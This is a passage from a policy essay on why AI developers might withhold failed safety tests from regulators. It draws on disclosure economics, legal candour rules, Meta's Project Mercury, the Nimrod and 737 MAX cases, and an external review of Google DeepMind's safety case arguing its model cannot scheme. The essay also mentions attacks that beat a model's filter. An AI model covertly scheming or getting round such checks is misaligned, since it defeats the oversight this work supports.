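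Polinsky and Shavell also considered a firm that must pay for any harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless. Consumers then expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk, so the disclosure rule makes no difference. This result is unlikely to apply to catastrophic AI risks, because the victims might never have used the model and no company could compensate them for a pandemic.

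Mandatory disclosure would clearly be best if the government could dictate exactly which tests firms run, but regulators know too little to do this well. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and needn't test how long the brake cables last.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a duty to disclose safety test results may deter some AI developers from testing rigorously. The EU's AI Act limits the problem by requiring developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. Developers also need to know what their products can do, so they would probably test coding and hacking skills anyway. They are most likely to skip expensive tests with little commercial use, such as the laboratory study of untrained people that Model N's developer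 cancelled.

#### Meta's abandoned research

Court filings against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, include allegations of this kind. In a 2020 project code-named Mercury, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using the two platforms. According to internal documents described in Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025), people who quit Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others.

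A filing on behalf of American school districts, made public in November 2025, alleges that Meta then stopped further research and decided internally that media coverage of the company had tainted the findings. Staff allegedly told Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global public policy at the time, that the conclusions were valid. One employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble how the tobacco industry treated its own research.

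Meta denies burying anything. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to LegalReader, he described the project as a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects", which they couldn't. In IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026), he said the pilot found only that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. He said the wider allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes" and were misleading.

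The methodological objection is serious. People know whether they have quit Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But the study would have had the same flaw if it had found no effect, and outsiders can't know whether Meta would have stopped it then. A better design might have settled the question. Project Mercury resembles a void test in a safety case. The reason for discounting it may be good, but the company chose that reason after seeing the result.

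Duffy (2026) reports a second case in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*. In 2018, Meta employees proposed a public audit of potentially compulsive features. They considered bringing in a prominent critic of the industry, but some feared he would recommend changes that the product teams wouldn't accept. Meta never carried out the audit. The company says it did other research on the subject, which led to parental controls and default protections for teenagers.

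If the school districts' account is right, Meta's behaviour fits the theory. No law required Meta to publish its researchers' results, but they could still reach Congress, the press or a court.

### What a developer risks if caught

A developer that cared only about money would withhold a result if the gain from withholding it exceeded the penalty times the chance of discovery. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $60 billion, which is realistic for one of the largest AI companies, and disclosing a failed test would delay its next model by a month. If the delay cost it 5% of that month's revenue, it would lose $250 million.

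California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which this company earns in about nine minutes. Withholding the weakness would be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught, because the state would have to prove 250 separate violations to cancel the gain.

In the EU, the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.8 billion, or 11 days' revenue. Withholding would pay only if the chance of discovery were below

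$250 million / $1.8 billion ≈ 14%.

But the Commission might impose less than the maximum fine. If the company expected a fine of $500 million, withholding would pay unless it put the chance of discovery at 50% or more. It is also unclear whether the rule on incomplete information covers a Model Report that nobody specifically requested.

The $250 million estimate may be too high, since a company loses less in profit than in revenue and some customers would buy a month later. With a true loss of $25 million, the maximum EU fine would deter withholding if the chance of discovery were at least 1.4%. California's maximum fine would still be far too small to deter it.

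Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, added penalties to his earlier model. A seller caught withholding pays damages equal to some multiple of the amount that buyers overpaid. For a given price, the seller's choice doesn't change until the chance of detection times that multiple exceeds 1. If the chance is 10%, the damages must be more than ten times the overpayment to change the choice. For the $250 million gain, the penalty would have to be over $2.5 billion, well above the EU's maximum for this company.

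Dye also found that, below this level, higher damages can make sellers disclose less often. Buyers expect to receive the damages if the seller is found to have hidden something, so they pay more for an asset that comes with no information, which makes silence more attractive. There is less reason to expect this effect from regulatory fines, which usually go to the government, but damages that customers win in court might produce it.

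### Documents that end up in court

Lawsuits can cost a company far more than these fines. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by American states over teenagers' use of social media, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). This is more than nine times the maximum EU fine in the example. The settlement ended the trial early, so it doesn't establish that the allegations were true, and the claims covered much more than hidden research. But it gives some idea of the sums a developer's lawyers have to consider.

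The threat of a lawsuit can push a developer to disclose a hazard, because hiding it looks terrible if someone is later hurt, but it can also make the developer afraid to write the hazard down. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* reports that the jury relied heavily on internal documents and research. A 2019 Meta presentation included the line, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

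The jury assigned Meta 70% of the liability and YouTube 30%. Hindustan Times links this split to the internal documents at the trial, most of which were about Meta. Jurors may also have thought Meta's products were more harmful, so the split doesn't prove that research increased Meta's share. But an executive could easily conclude that the company would have been better off doing less internal research.

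The same fear applies to a submission. If Model N later helped someone carry out a serious attack, the victims' lawyers would want to know whether the developer had foreseen it. They could find the answer in a Model Report that described the three attacks that beat the filter. EU law requires the AI Office to keep the report's trade secrets confidential, but an American court might order the developer to hand over its own copy.

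Kolt and colleagues list legal liability and damage to reputation among the main obstacles to reporting. They also describe a coordination problem, in which each developer hesitates to report its weaknesses without assurance that competitors will do the same. A developer that reports three successful attacks may look worse than a rival that reports none, even if the rival never attacked its own filter. Unravelling should protect the candid developer by making readers distrust the rival's silence, but only if they think the rival probably has results to hide.

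### When saying less is safer

The unravelling argument depends on laws against false statements, since buyers could ignore a label if the seller were free to make up the number of apples. In practice, these laws can also discourage developers from speaking. Unlike the apple seller, who knows how many apples are in the box, a developer may be wrong about what its model can do, so a confident statement could later look misleading. An executive with no duty to discuss catastrophic risk in an interview or a blog post may find it safest to avoid the subject.

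SB 53's good-faith exception should reduce the fear of disclosing a weakness. But the company would have to defend its statement to use the exception, and a lawyer reviewing a blog post will usually prefer one that needs no defence.

The effect is weaker where the law requires disclosure. A large developer in California must publish a transparency report, so it can't avoid the penalty for misleading statements by publishing nothing, and the ban on such statements makes the report more reliable. The developer can still choose how much detail to give. "Our safeguards reduce the risk of misuse" is much harder to disprove than "our filter blocked 37 of 40 attacks", but it gives the regulator much less information.

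A rule against false statements probably does more good alongside a detailed list of required contents than on its own. If the report must state how many attacks were tried and how many succeeded, a vague sentence no longer complies.

### Withholding without bad faith

A developer can also withhold a weakness without realizing it. People tend to examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning. A team that has worked on Model N for a year and believes it is safe will naturally suspect a mistake when the model fails a test, and will look through the logs for one. When the model passes, the same team is likely to move on to the next test.

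Checking only failed runs for faults can bias the results even if every decision to void a test is correct. In the earlier example, an unsafe model passes the test with probability 0.2. Suppose that half of all runs contain a real fault that would justify voiding them but has no effect on the result. The team checks only the runs that fail, voids those with a fault and repeats them until it gets a result it can count.

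If p is the chance that an unsafe model ends up with a pass, then

p = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × p,

because the model either passes at once or fails in a faulty run and gets another try. Solving this gives p = 0.33. The unsafe model's chance of passing has risen from 20% to 33%, though nobody has lied and every voided run really did have a fault. By the same calculation, a safe model's chance rises from 90% to about 95%. A reported pass now justifies about 74% confidence that the model is safe, down from 82%.

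Checking passes as carefully as failures would remove the bias, since the team would then void both at the same rate. Recording every voided run would also help, because a regulator that saw nine voided failures and no voided passes would have good reason to ask how the team looked for faults.

Motivated reasoning can also affect what a team thinks is worth reporting. An engineer may sincerely believe the early checkpoint's virology score is irrelevant and never ask why the final model scored lower. Barrett and colleagues write that developers who assess their own systems have "inevitable blindspots". They recommend using critics, some from outside the company, whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the reasoning.

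Penalties do little to prevent this kind of withholding, because people who don't think they are hiding anything have no reason to fear getting caught. A large fine might persuade the company to set up better checks, but it won't make an engineer doubt a convenient explanation.

### The case for telling the regulator anyway

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety documentation benefits responsible developers. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, which can be a stricter standard than common industry practice. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats went without one. A court might similarly expect an AI developer to follow a published risk-management standard that its competitors ignore. A developer with good records could show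 that it had looked for hazards and dealt with them.

Decker and Rauhut consulted judges, attorneys and insurers for their research on nuclear security. They found that documenting good governance can significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and finance easier to obtain. Ignoring known problems can be disastrous. Other researchers found that Japan's nuclear industry had encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the Fukushima accident in 2011.

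The evidence on liability concerns companies in a different industry that manage their risks well, and AI developers don't yet face the same scrutiny from insurers. A record of a hazard helps a company in court if the company also documented how it fixed the hazard, but if it launched without a fix, the record can be used to prove that it knew about the danger.

Trust may be a better reason for disclosure. Grossman assumed that the buyer would never deal with the seller again because that gives the seller the most reason to hide information. But frontier developers deal with the same regulators at every release. A developer caught hiding one failed test has shown that it runs tests it doesn't report. In terms of Dye's model, the regulator would lower its estimate of q for that developer and be more suspicious of every later silence. The developer could gain the $250 million from one release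 but face delays and extra demands for information at many others.

The risk of losing trust deters a developer from hiding a result only if someone eventually finds it. The Project Mercury findings date from 2020 and became public five years later, after litigation forced their release. An AI company may replace a model several times in five years. Managers who expect to have left the company or sold their shares by then may not worry much about a later loss of trust.

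## How does a submission differ from an adversarial proceeding?

In an adversarial proceeding, an opposing party has its own reason to find and present the other side's weaknesses. The Project Mercury findings, for example, became public because school districts had sued Meta, and their lawyers had a reason to look for damaging research. A regulator reading a submission usually has no opposing party to help find its weaknesses.

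### How a lawsuit exposes bad facts

Suppose criminals use Model M to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the developer. Before trial, in a stage American courts call discovery, each side can demand documents, send written questions and question witnesses under oath. The hospital's lawyers could ask for every document about Model M's ability to find or exploit software flaws. The developer would have to hand over the second team's result, 22 solved tasks out of 50, even if it considered the test void. At trial, the lawyers could cross-examine the engineer who reported the 6 solved tasks and ask whether anyone at the company had got a different number.

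The AI Office can also send a broad request for documents, but the hospital's lawyers have more reason to follow up on a vague answer, because their client's money is at stake.

An advocate can usually stay silent about bad facts if nobody asks. The US federal rules require each side to volunteer the documents and witnesses it may use to support its own case, but not the ones that would hurt it. Under the version of the professional rules published by North Dakota Courts, a lawyer must tell the court about directly adverse legal authority that the other side has missed. The lawyer has no general duty to volunteer adverse facts, but can't lie about them. This silence is allowed because the opponent is expected to find and present those facts.

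In an adversarial proceeding, the opponent sometimes fails to discover what the other side has hidden. *Therasense v. Becton* (2011), a decision of the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court that hears patent cases, describes an example that reached the Supreme Court in 1933. A patent owner knew that someone else might have used the invention first, and paid him to keep quiet and to sign a false statement that his use was an abandoned experiment. The first competitor the owner sued never learned of this and lost. The next two found out, and the courts dismissed the claims against them.

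In the other case, decided in 1945, a company called Automotive discovered that a rival patent applicant had lied under oath. Instead of telling the patent office, it settled with the rival, took over his application and later tried to enforce the resulting patent. An opponent exposes a weakness only if it gains more by disclosing it than by making a private deal. A competitor that found a flaw in Model M might also keep quiet, especially if its own model had the same flaw.

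Discovery also comes late for safety purposes because it requires a lawsuit, which usually means someone has already suffered harm. Even then, a court order or settlement can keep the documents confidential.

### When nobody is on the other side

Courts sometimes hear from only one side, for example when a lawyer asks for an emergency order to freeze a bank account before its owner can empty it. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings*, from a book on litigation ethics, describes the judge in such a hearing as "wholly dependent" on the lawyer for the facts. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3(d) therefore requires the lawyer to tell the judge all material facts known to the lawyer that would allow an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse". North Dakota's version omits the word "material".

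A regulator reading Model M's safety case is in much the same position as the judge. If Rule 3.3(d) applied, a company lawyer who knew about the 22 solved tasks would have to mention them. But the rule binds only lawyers and covers only what they know, so the result would stay hidden if nobody had told the legal department.

Model Rule 3.3(d) wouldn't normally apply to a safety submission. Rule 3.9, which covers lawyers appearing before agencies that are not acting as courts, applies other parts of Rule 3.3 but not 3.3(d). The official comments also exclude licence applications and routine reporting from Rule 3.9. A lawyer therefore owes more candour to a judge considering a temporary order than to an office receiving a report on a frontier model.

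#### Patent applications

Patent examiners also usually decide applications without an opposing party. They judge whether an invention is new and not obvious in light of "prior art" (earlier inventions and publications). eCFR's *Duty to disclose information material to patentability*, the text of 37 CFR 1.56, imposes a duty of candour on the inventors, their attorneys and anyone else on the applicant's side who is substantively involved in the application. Each of them must disclose the material information they know. An engineer in this group can comply by telling the inventor or the attorney.

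Information is material if it adds something to the record and either contradicts a position the applicant takes or establishes a "prima facie" case against the patent, meaning one that would succeed if the applicant offered no evidence in reply. Under the second condition, an applicant who has a good answer to a damaging document must still submit the document, along with the answer.

A safety regulator could adopt nearly the same definition. The developer would then have to report the 22 solved tasks, because they contradict line 3 of Model M's safety case, which claims that the model is worse than an apprentice even with an attacker's tools. The developer could still explain why it voided the test. This definition seems easier to apply than "relevant", because anyone can check whether a test result and a sentence in the safety case can both be true.

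The patent rule has gaps that would matter for AI. The duty to disclose covers only claims that the applicant is still making, so a developer under a similar rule could delete its claim about cyberattacks and withhold the result. The second team would also have no duty to disclose if it had no part in preparing the submission. Patent examiners can search for prior art themselves because much of it is public, so the patent office depends less on candour than the AI Office, which cannot search for tests that exist only on a company's servers.

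#### Brady v. Maryland

A criminal trial has two sides, but the prosecution often controls most of the evidence. John Brady, on trial for murder in Maryland, admitted taking part in the crime but said his companion, Donald Boblit, did the killing. Brady's lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecution showed him several but withheld one in which Boblit admitted the killing.

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who withholds favourable evidence after a request violates the defendant's right to due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Later decisions removed the need for a request, and in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) the court required prosecutors to find out what the police working on the case know.

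A similar rule for frontier AI would require the developer to hand over any evidence that supports refusing or restricting its model. Good faith would not be an excuse, although it can be in California. The rule in *Kyles* would be at least as useful, because it would require the people writing a submission to ask the company's own testers what they had found.

The weakness of *Brady* is that the prosecutor decides what is material, and the defence can't challenge a decision it doesn't know about. Brady learned of the missing statement only after an appeal court had upheld his conviction. He had a strong reason to keep looking, much stronger than that of an official who has already accepted a Model Report.

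### When do opponents bring out the truth?

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It assumes that the parties' information is verifiable. A sophisticated decision-maker who is well informed about the issues and the parties' motives may not need competition, because he or she can draw the right conclusion from one party's silence. Competition generally isn't enough for a decision-maker who lacks that sophistication or knowledge, but it can reduce or even remove the need for either when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

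In a simple version of Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full disclosure, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. If Model M is safe, its developer wants everyone to know. If it is dangerous, the people it might harm would want that known, but they can't prove it. Competitors can test the public version but can't see the developer's records. Some employees could prove it, but they may fear losing their jobs. The regulator can't easily do without an opponent, because it knows what the developer wants but not which tests the developer has run.

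A simplified example shows how much an opponent can add. Suppose half of all models are unsafe. A developer has a 90% chance of knowing whether its model is safe, and an opponent has a 30% chance. Each can prove what it knows or say nothing, but can't lie. The developer speaks only when it knows the model is safe, and the opponent only when it knows the model is unsafe. If neither reveals anything, the regulator has to choose a default. The table gives the share of models on which the regulator makes the wrong decision.

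| Who provides the evidence | Regulator rejects after silence | Regulator approves after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 5% | 50% |
| Developer, and an opponent with a 30% chance of knowing | 5% | 35% |
| Developer, and an opponent with a 90% chance of knowing | 5% | 5% |
| Neutral investigator with a 60% chance of knowing, and no parties | 20% | 20% |

A regulator that rejects after silence makes a mistake only when the model is safe and the developer doesn't know it, which happens in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of cases, with or without an opponent. A regulator that approves after silence lets through every unsafe model that the opponent fails to expose, so its error rate depends on how much the opponent knows.

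#### Who has to prove what

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared a contest between two parties with an arbitrator who investigates alone. He assumed that the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. He found the contest strictly better because it lets the arbitrator assign the burden of proof effectively. In the table, the investigator's 60% is the average of the parties' 90% and 30%. The contest still makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the investigator, as long as the better-informed developer has to prove its case.

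An earlier version, Shin (1997), attributes the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which isn't true of the arbitrator's information. If the two parties in the example each had a 60% chance of knowing, the contest would give the wrong result 20% of the time, the same as the neutral investigator. If their chances were instead 90% and 30%, the average would still be 60%, but the error rate would fall to 5%.

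The AI Office almost certainly knows less than Shin's arbitrator, which strengthens the argument for making the developer prove safety. The regulator still needs someone to oppose the developer. The developer alone also gives 5% in the table, but that figure requires a regulator that can reject a model, which California's can't, and it assumes that proof of safety is conclusive. Model M's 6 solved tasks would look like proof if nobody produced the 22.

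Shin's result doesn't always hold. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither system is better in every case. In their model, a contest compares each side's most favourable piece of evidence, while a neutral investigator averages all the evidence. Suppose Model M had solved 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 22 tasks in seven runs. In a contest, the regulator would see the 6 and the 22, and an investigator would report an average of 9.6. The average is the better guide if the 22 came from a scoring error. But if the model had been given a debugging tool for that run, the average would hide the most important fact, which is that the model can solve 22 tasks with the tool.

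#### Who has a reason to search

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a different argument for having two sides, based on effort. Suppose the regulator will allow a limited release unless it learns something new. Evidence of safety would lead to a full release, evidence of danger would stop the release, and evidence of both would leave the limited release in place. An investigator earns a bonus only if the decision changes.

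Suppose an investigator can search for evidence of danger and for evidence of safety, each search succeeds half the time, and the investigator earns a bonus only if exactly one kind of evidence turns up. An investigator who looks only for danger earns the bonus 50% of the time. One who looks for both also earns it 50% of the time, because that is how often exactly one search succeeds, so the second search brings no extra pay. Two advocates, each paid for moving the decision in their own direction, would both have a reason to search.

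The argument assumes that investigators' rewards depend on the decision and not directly on how hard they look. Regulators pay their staff salaries, so the problem is probably milder for them. But the developer pays many people to gather evidence that its model is safe enough to release, and often nobody outside the company has the job of gathering evidence that it isn't. The argument also doesn't show that advocates will hand over evidence that hurts their own side, so a newly appointed opponent might search hard and still never see the second team's test.

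An adversarial proceeding also depends on what each side can spend. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that an adversarial contest achieves any given level of justice at lower social cost. However, each side's wealth limits its investigation, so a neutral inquiry that the state controls and funds may still be better. Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, in *Information Gatekeepers*, modelled two adversaries who pay to gather public evidence. When evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side gathers less and the other gathers more. People in a laboratory experiment behaved much as the model predicted.

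An outside critic with no access to a developer's systems would find it very hard to gather evidence. By this logic, the developer would respond to a weak critic by gathering more favourable evidence. The real imbalance is probably worse than the model's, because the model assumes that both sides see everything either one finds.

### When applicants disclose too much

*Therasense* began with a fairly clear omission. In 1984 Abbott applied for a patent on a blood-sugar test strip. Over the next thirteen years examiners repeatedly rejected the application, often because of an earlier Abbott patent. In 1997 Abbott tried a new argument, that its sensor, unlike the earlier one, needed no protective membrane to test whole blood. But the earlier patent said such a membrane was used "optionally, but preferably" with live blood. Abbott's research director declared that experts would not have taken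 this to mean that the membrane was optional for whole blood. Abbott did not disclose that its European lawyers had told the European Patent Office a few years earlier that the same words clearly made the membrane optional.

The American examiner never received the European briefs. They came up in court after Abbott sued its competitors for infringement, and the trial judge ruled that Abbott could not enforce the patent.

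On appeal, the Federal Circuit was more concerned about how such rulings had affected other applicants. Courts had lowered the standards for intent and materiality to encourage disclosure. They had at times accepted negligence as proof of intent to deceive, and had treated information as material if a "reasonable examiner" would consider it important. The penalty was losing the whole patent, and sometimes related ones. A 1988 paper estimated that 80% of infringement cases included an accusation of such deception.

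Patent lawyers protected their clients by sending the examiner nearly everything. In one application they submitted 900 references without indicating which ones mattered. If three were important and the examiner had time to read 45 chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the three would be about 14%.

The court had already tried raising the standard for intent alone, but applicants kept submitting too many documents. In 2011 it raised the standards for both intent and materiality. A challenger now has to show that the applicant knew of the information, knew that it was material, and deliberately withheld it. The information generally counts as material only if the patent office would have refused the claim had it known of it. The court sent the case back to the trial judge, who applied the new test in 2012 and again ruled against Abbott.

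Some of the evidence for the flood came from lawyers' and industry groups, which had an interest in a weaker rule, but the US government also complained about it. Four judges dissented, and Shifley's *Therasense on Patent Inequitable Conduct* quotes their warning that the majority "comes close to abolishing" the doctrine.

The duty to disclose did not shrink. Gibson Dunn (2011) notes that the court declined to adopt the patent office's definition of material, so applicants must still disclose some information that the courts will not punish them for withholding. The office proposed changing its definition in *Revision of the Duty To Disclose Information in Patent Applications* (2016), but the eCFR still had the older one in June 2026.

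For AI, the usual test of what is "material", a reasonable reader's judgement, closely resembles the "reasonable examiner" standard that the court abandoned. If the penalty for omissions were severe enough, Model N's developer might send the regulator 10,000 transcripts and leave it to find the three successful attacks on the filter. For now, this is a smaller danger than silence, because California's penalties are low and competitors have little to gain from accusing a developer of an omission.

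Copying the court's solution would also be a mistake in California, because the state makes no licensing decision that a missing test could change. A better rule would require developers to list the results that most weaken the safety case, state which claim each one affects, and attach the remaining results. A developer that put the 22 solved tasks on page 4,000 of an appendix would break this rule. The patent rule's exemption for repetitive information would also help, since a regulator rarely needs thirty transcripts of the same failure.

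### Adding an opponent to a safety case

A regulator can't wait for a lawsuit, but someone can challenge the safety case before release, as an opposing party would in court. The easiest way is to keep a written record of defeaters and the developer's answers to them. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters by how much each could damage the case, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. If the regulator received the ranking, it could start with the most serious doubts. But the developer's employees usually write the record, and they can't include doubts about a test they have never heard of.

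A counter-case goes further. It is a structured argument, with its own claims and evidence, that the safety case doesn't justify releasing the system. Someone who had read only Model M's submission could write this one:

1. Claim: the developer has not shown that Model M is worse than an apprentice with an attacker's tools.
2. Attackers can give the model a debugging tool and let it try each task many times.
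3. The reported test did not include those conditions.
4. The developer reports no other test that did.

Line 4 works rather like a discovery request. If the regulator requires an answer, the developer has to produce the second team's result, say something false or conspicuously avoid the question. A list of separate doubts is easier to dismiss, because the developer can call each one minor without considering them together.

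#### The 2026 review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Outside reviewers can do both jobs. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend.

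Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, or roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as an opponent would. Each read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed it, so that they wouldn't influence each other. Two of them later checked every step of the argument, taking one branch each and then criticising each other's work. The team also worked out for itself how the system could cause severe harm, and wrote three counter-cases in which it challenged the use of test results, the reliance on human oversight and the lack of evidence about the company's own processes.

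Much of what they needed was missing from the published material:

- The safety case didn't define "severe harm". The reviewers wrote their own definition, with thresholds such as $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths in a single incident.
- It didn't specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails.
- It covered "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
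- It came with no hazard log and no targets for reducing risk.
- It listed some defeaters but didn't estimate the remaining risk from them or explain why that risk was acceptable.

The reviewers couldn't establish whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model or had meant it only as research. They also couldn't tell whether the missing engineering documents were private or had never existed. Similarly, when a developer reports no result for a test, a regulator can't tell whether the developer withheld the result or never ran the test.

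The reviewers also checked whether the evidence was what the safety case said it was. For the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, the safety case cited "threat modelling and examples", but they found little more than a short paragraph asserting it. They responded with public counterexamples, such as Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million after its faulty software sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes. Outsiders can challenge a developer's reasoning this way without its records, but they can't find a failed test that the company left out of everything it published.

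Because contact was limited, the reviewers also wasted time reconstructing hazards and system descriptions that the company may already have had. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing documents. Many of their later findings had already appeared in the initial individual readings, so even a short first review could be useful to a regulator.

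Their recommendations would make it easier to notice what a developer has left out. A developer should identify the weakest parts of its argument and say what evidence would overturn it. It should also give reviewers representative logs and examples of failures and near misses. If it has to withhold something for security or commercial reasons, it should say that the material exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. But the recommendations don't include listing every test the developer ran, so Model M's developer could supply representative logs and a few example failures and still leave out the 22 solved tasks.

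The review is limited evidence about Google DeepMind. The reviewers applied the standards for a release decision to what may have been a research paper, and they used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped create. They also praised the safety case as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model. Its openness made the criticism possible, and they acknowledge that publishing such criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases at all.

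Speed is another obstacle. The safety case was meant to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. A three-month review that began on the day of publication would have left about one month to use its findings.

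## What happened when other industries withheld hazards and failed tests?

After a disaster, investigators can often find out whether a company withheld a document or never had it, because they can demand records and question witnesses. They have done so for a military aircraft, an airliner, a tower block and a self-driving car. A fifth case began when two researchers compared pesticide companies' filings in the United States and Europe. Of the five, it comes closest to measuring how often companies withhold results.

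### The Nimrod: a hazard nobody finished assessing

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, blamed design flaws introduced between 1969 and 1989.

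BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2004, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the last part. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, and both include H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe. BAE's engineers had therefore listed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft but hadn't properly assessed it.

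At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that the work was complete. According to the review, BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the customer signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

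The customer could probably have discovered the problem by reading BAE's reports. The review criticises the project team for not reading them carefully, and QinetiQ for approving the work without reading any of them. The project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable", which the review found plainly wrong. Many people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

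The ministry had also weakened its own checks. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a target to cut logistics costs by 20%, the abolition of the post of RAF chief engineer and the end of the flight safety inspectorate. In 1998 a review team warned that shrinking resources threatened the Nimrod's safety, but officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

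BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised. According to a presentation by UK MAA (2014), the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations and set up a Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. It rejected Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", a name he had hoped would stop their authors from assuming the system was safe.

### The 737 MAX: a slow pilot in a simulator

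Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in similar circumstances. A faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS in both crashes, which killed 346 people on board.

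The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond quickly if MCAS activated by mistake. In simulator tests they typically took about four seconds, but in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The committee received about 600,000 pages of records during its 18-month investigation and found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

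The regulator needed to know that the fault was manageable only if pilots reacted as quickly as assumed, and could be fatal if they didn't. Even if four seconds was the typical reaction time and the ten seconds came from one slow pilot, as Boeing could argue, thousands of pilots would fly the plane and some of them would be slow.

The FAA also relied on Boeing employees to do some of the certification work on its behalf, and some of these employees knew about the ten-second result. A regulator that delegates checks this way may not learn of a bad result even when its own representatives know about it.

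According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, a House committee report accuses Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the five main factors the committee identified, along with production pressure and faulty assumptions.

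Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate. If Boeing and the FAA were right, a company could lawfully withhold a result like the ten-second test.

The criminal case covered only what Boeing told the FAA group that decides what training airline pilots need. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, and in a settlement the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group. The pilots learned in 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than they had told the FAA, but they didn't correct the record. The FAA then left MCAS out of its report on pilot training. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and about $244 million of it a criminal penalty.

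Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, with fraud. His lawyers argued that engineers hadn't kept him informed about changes to MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the settlement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the department's request, after Boeing agreed to commit about $1.1 billion to a fine, compensation for families and safety improvements.

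### Grenfell Tower: a void test kept from the certifier

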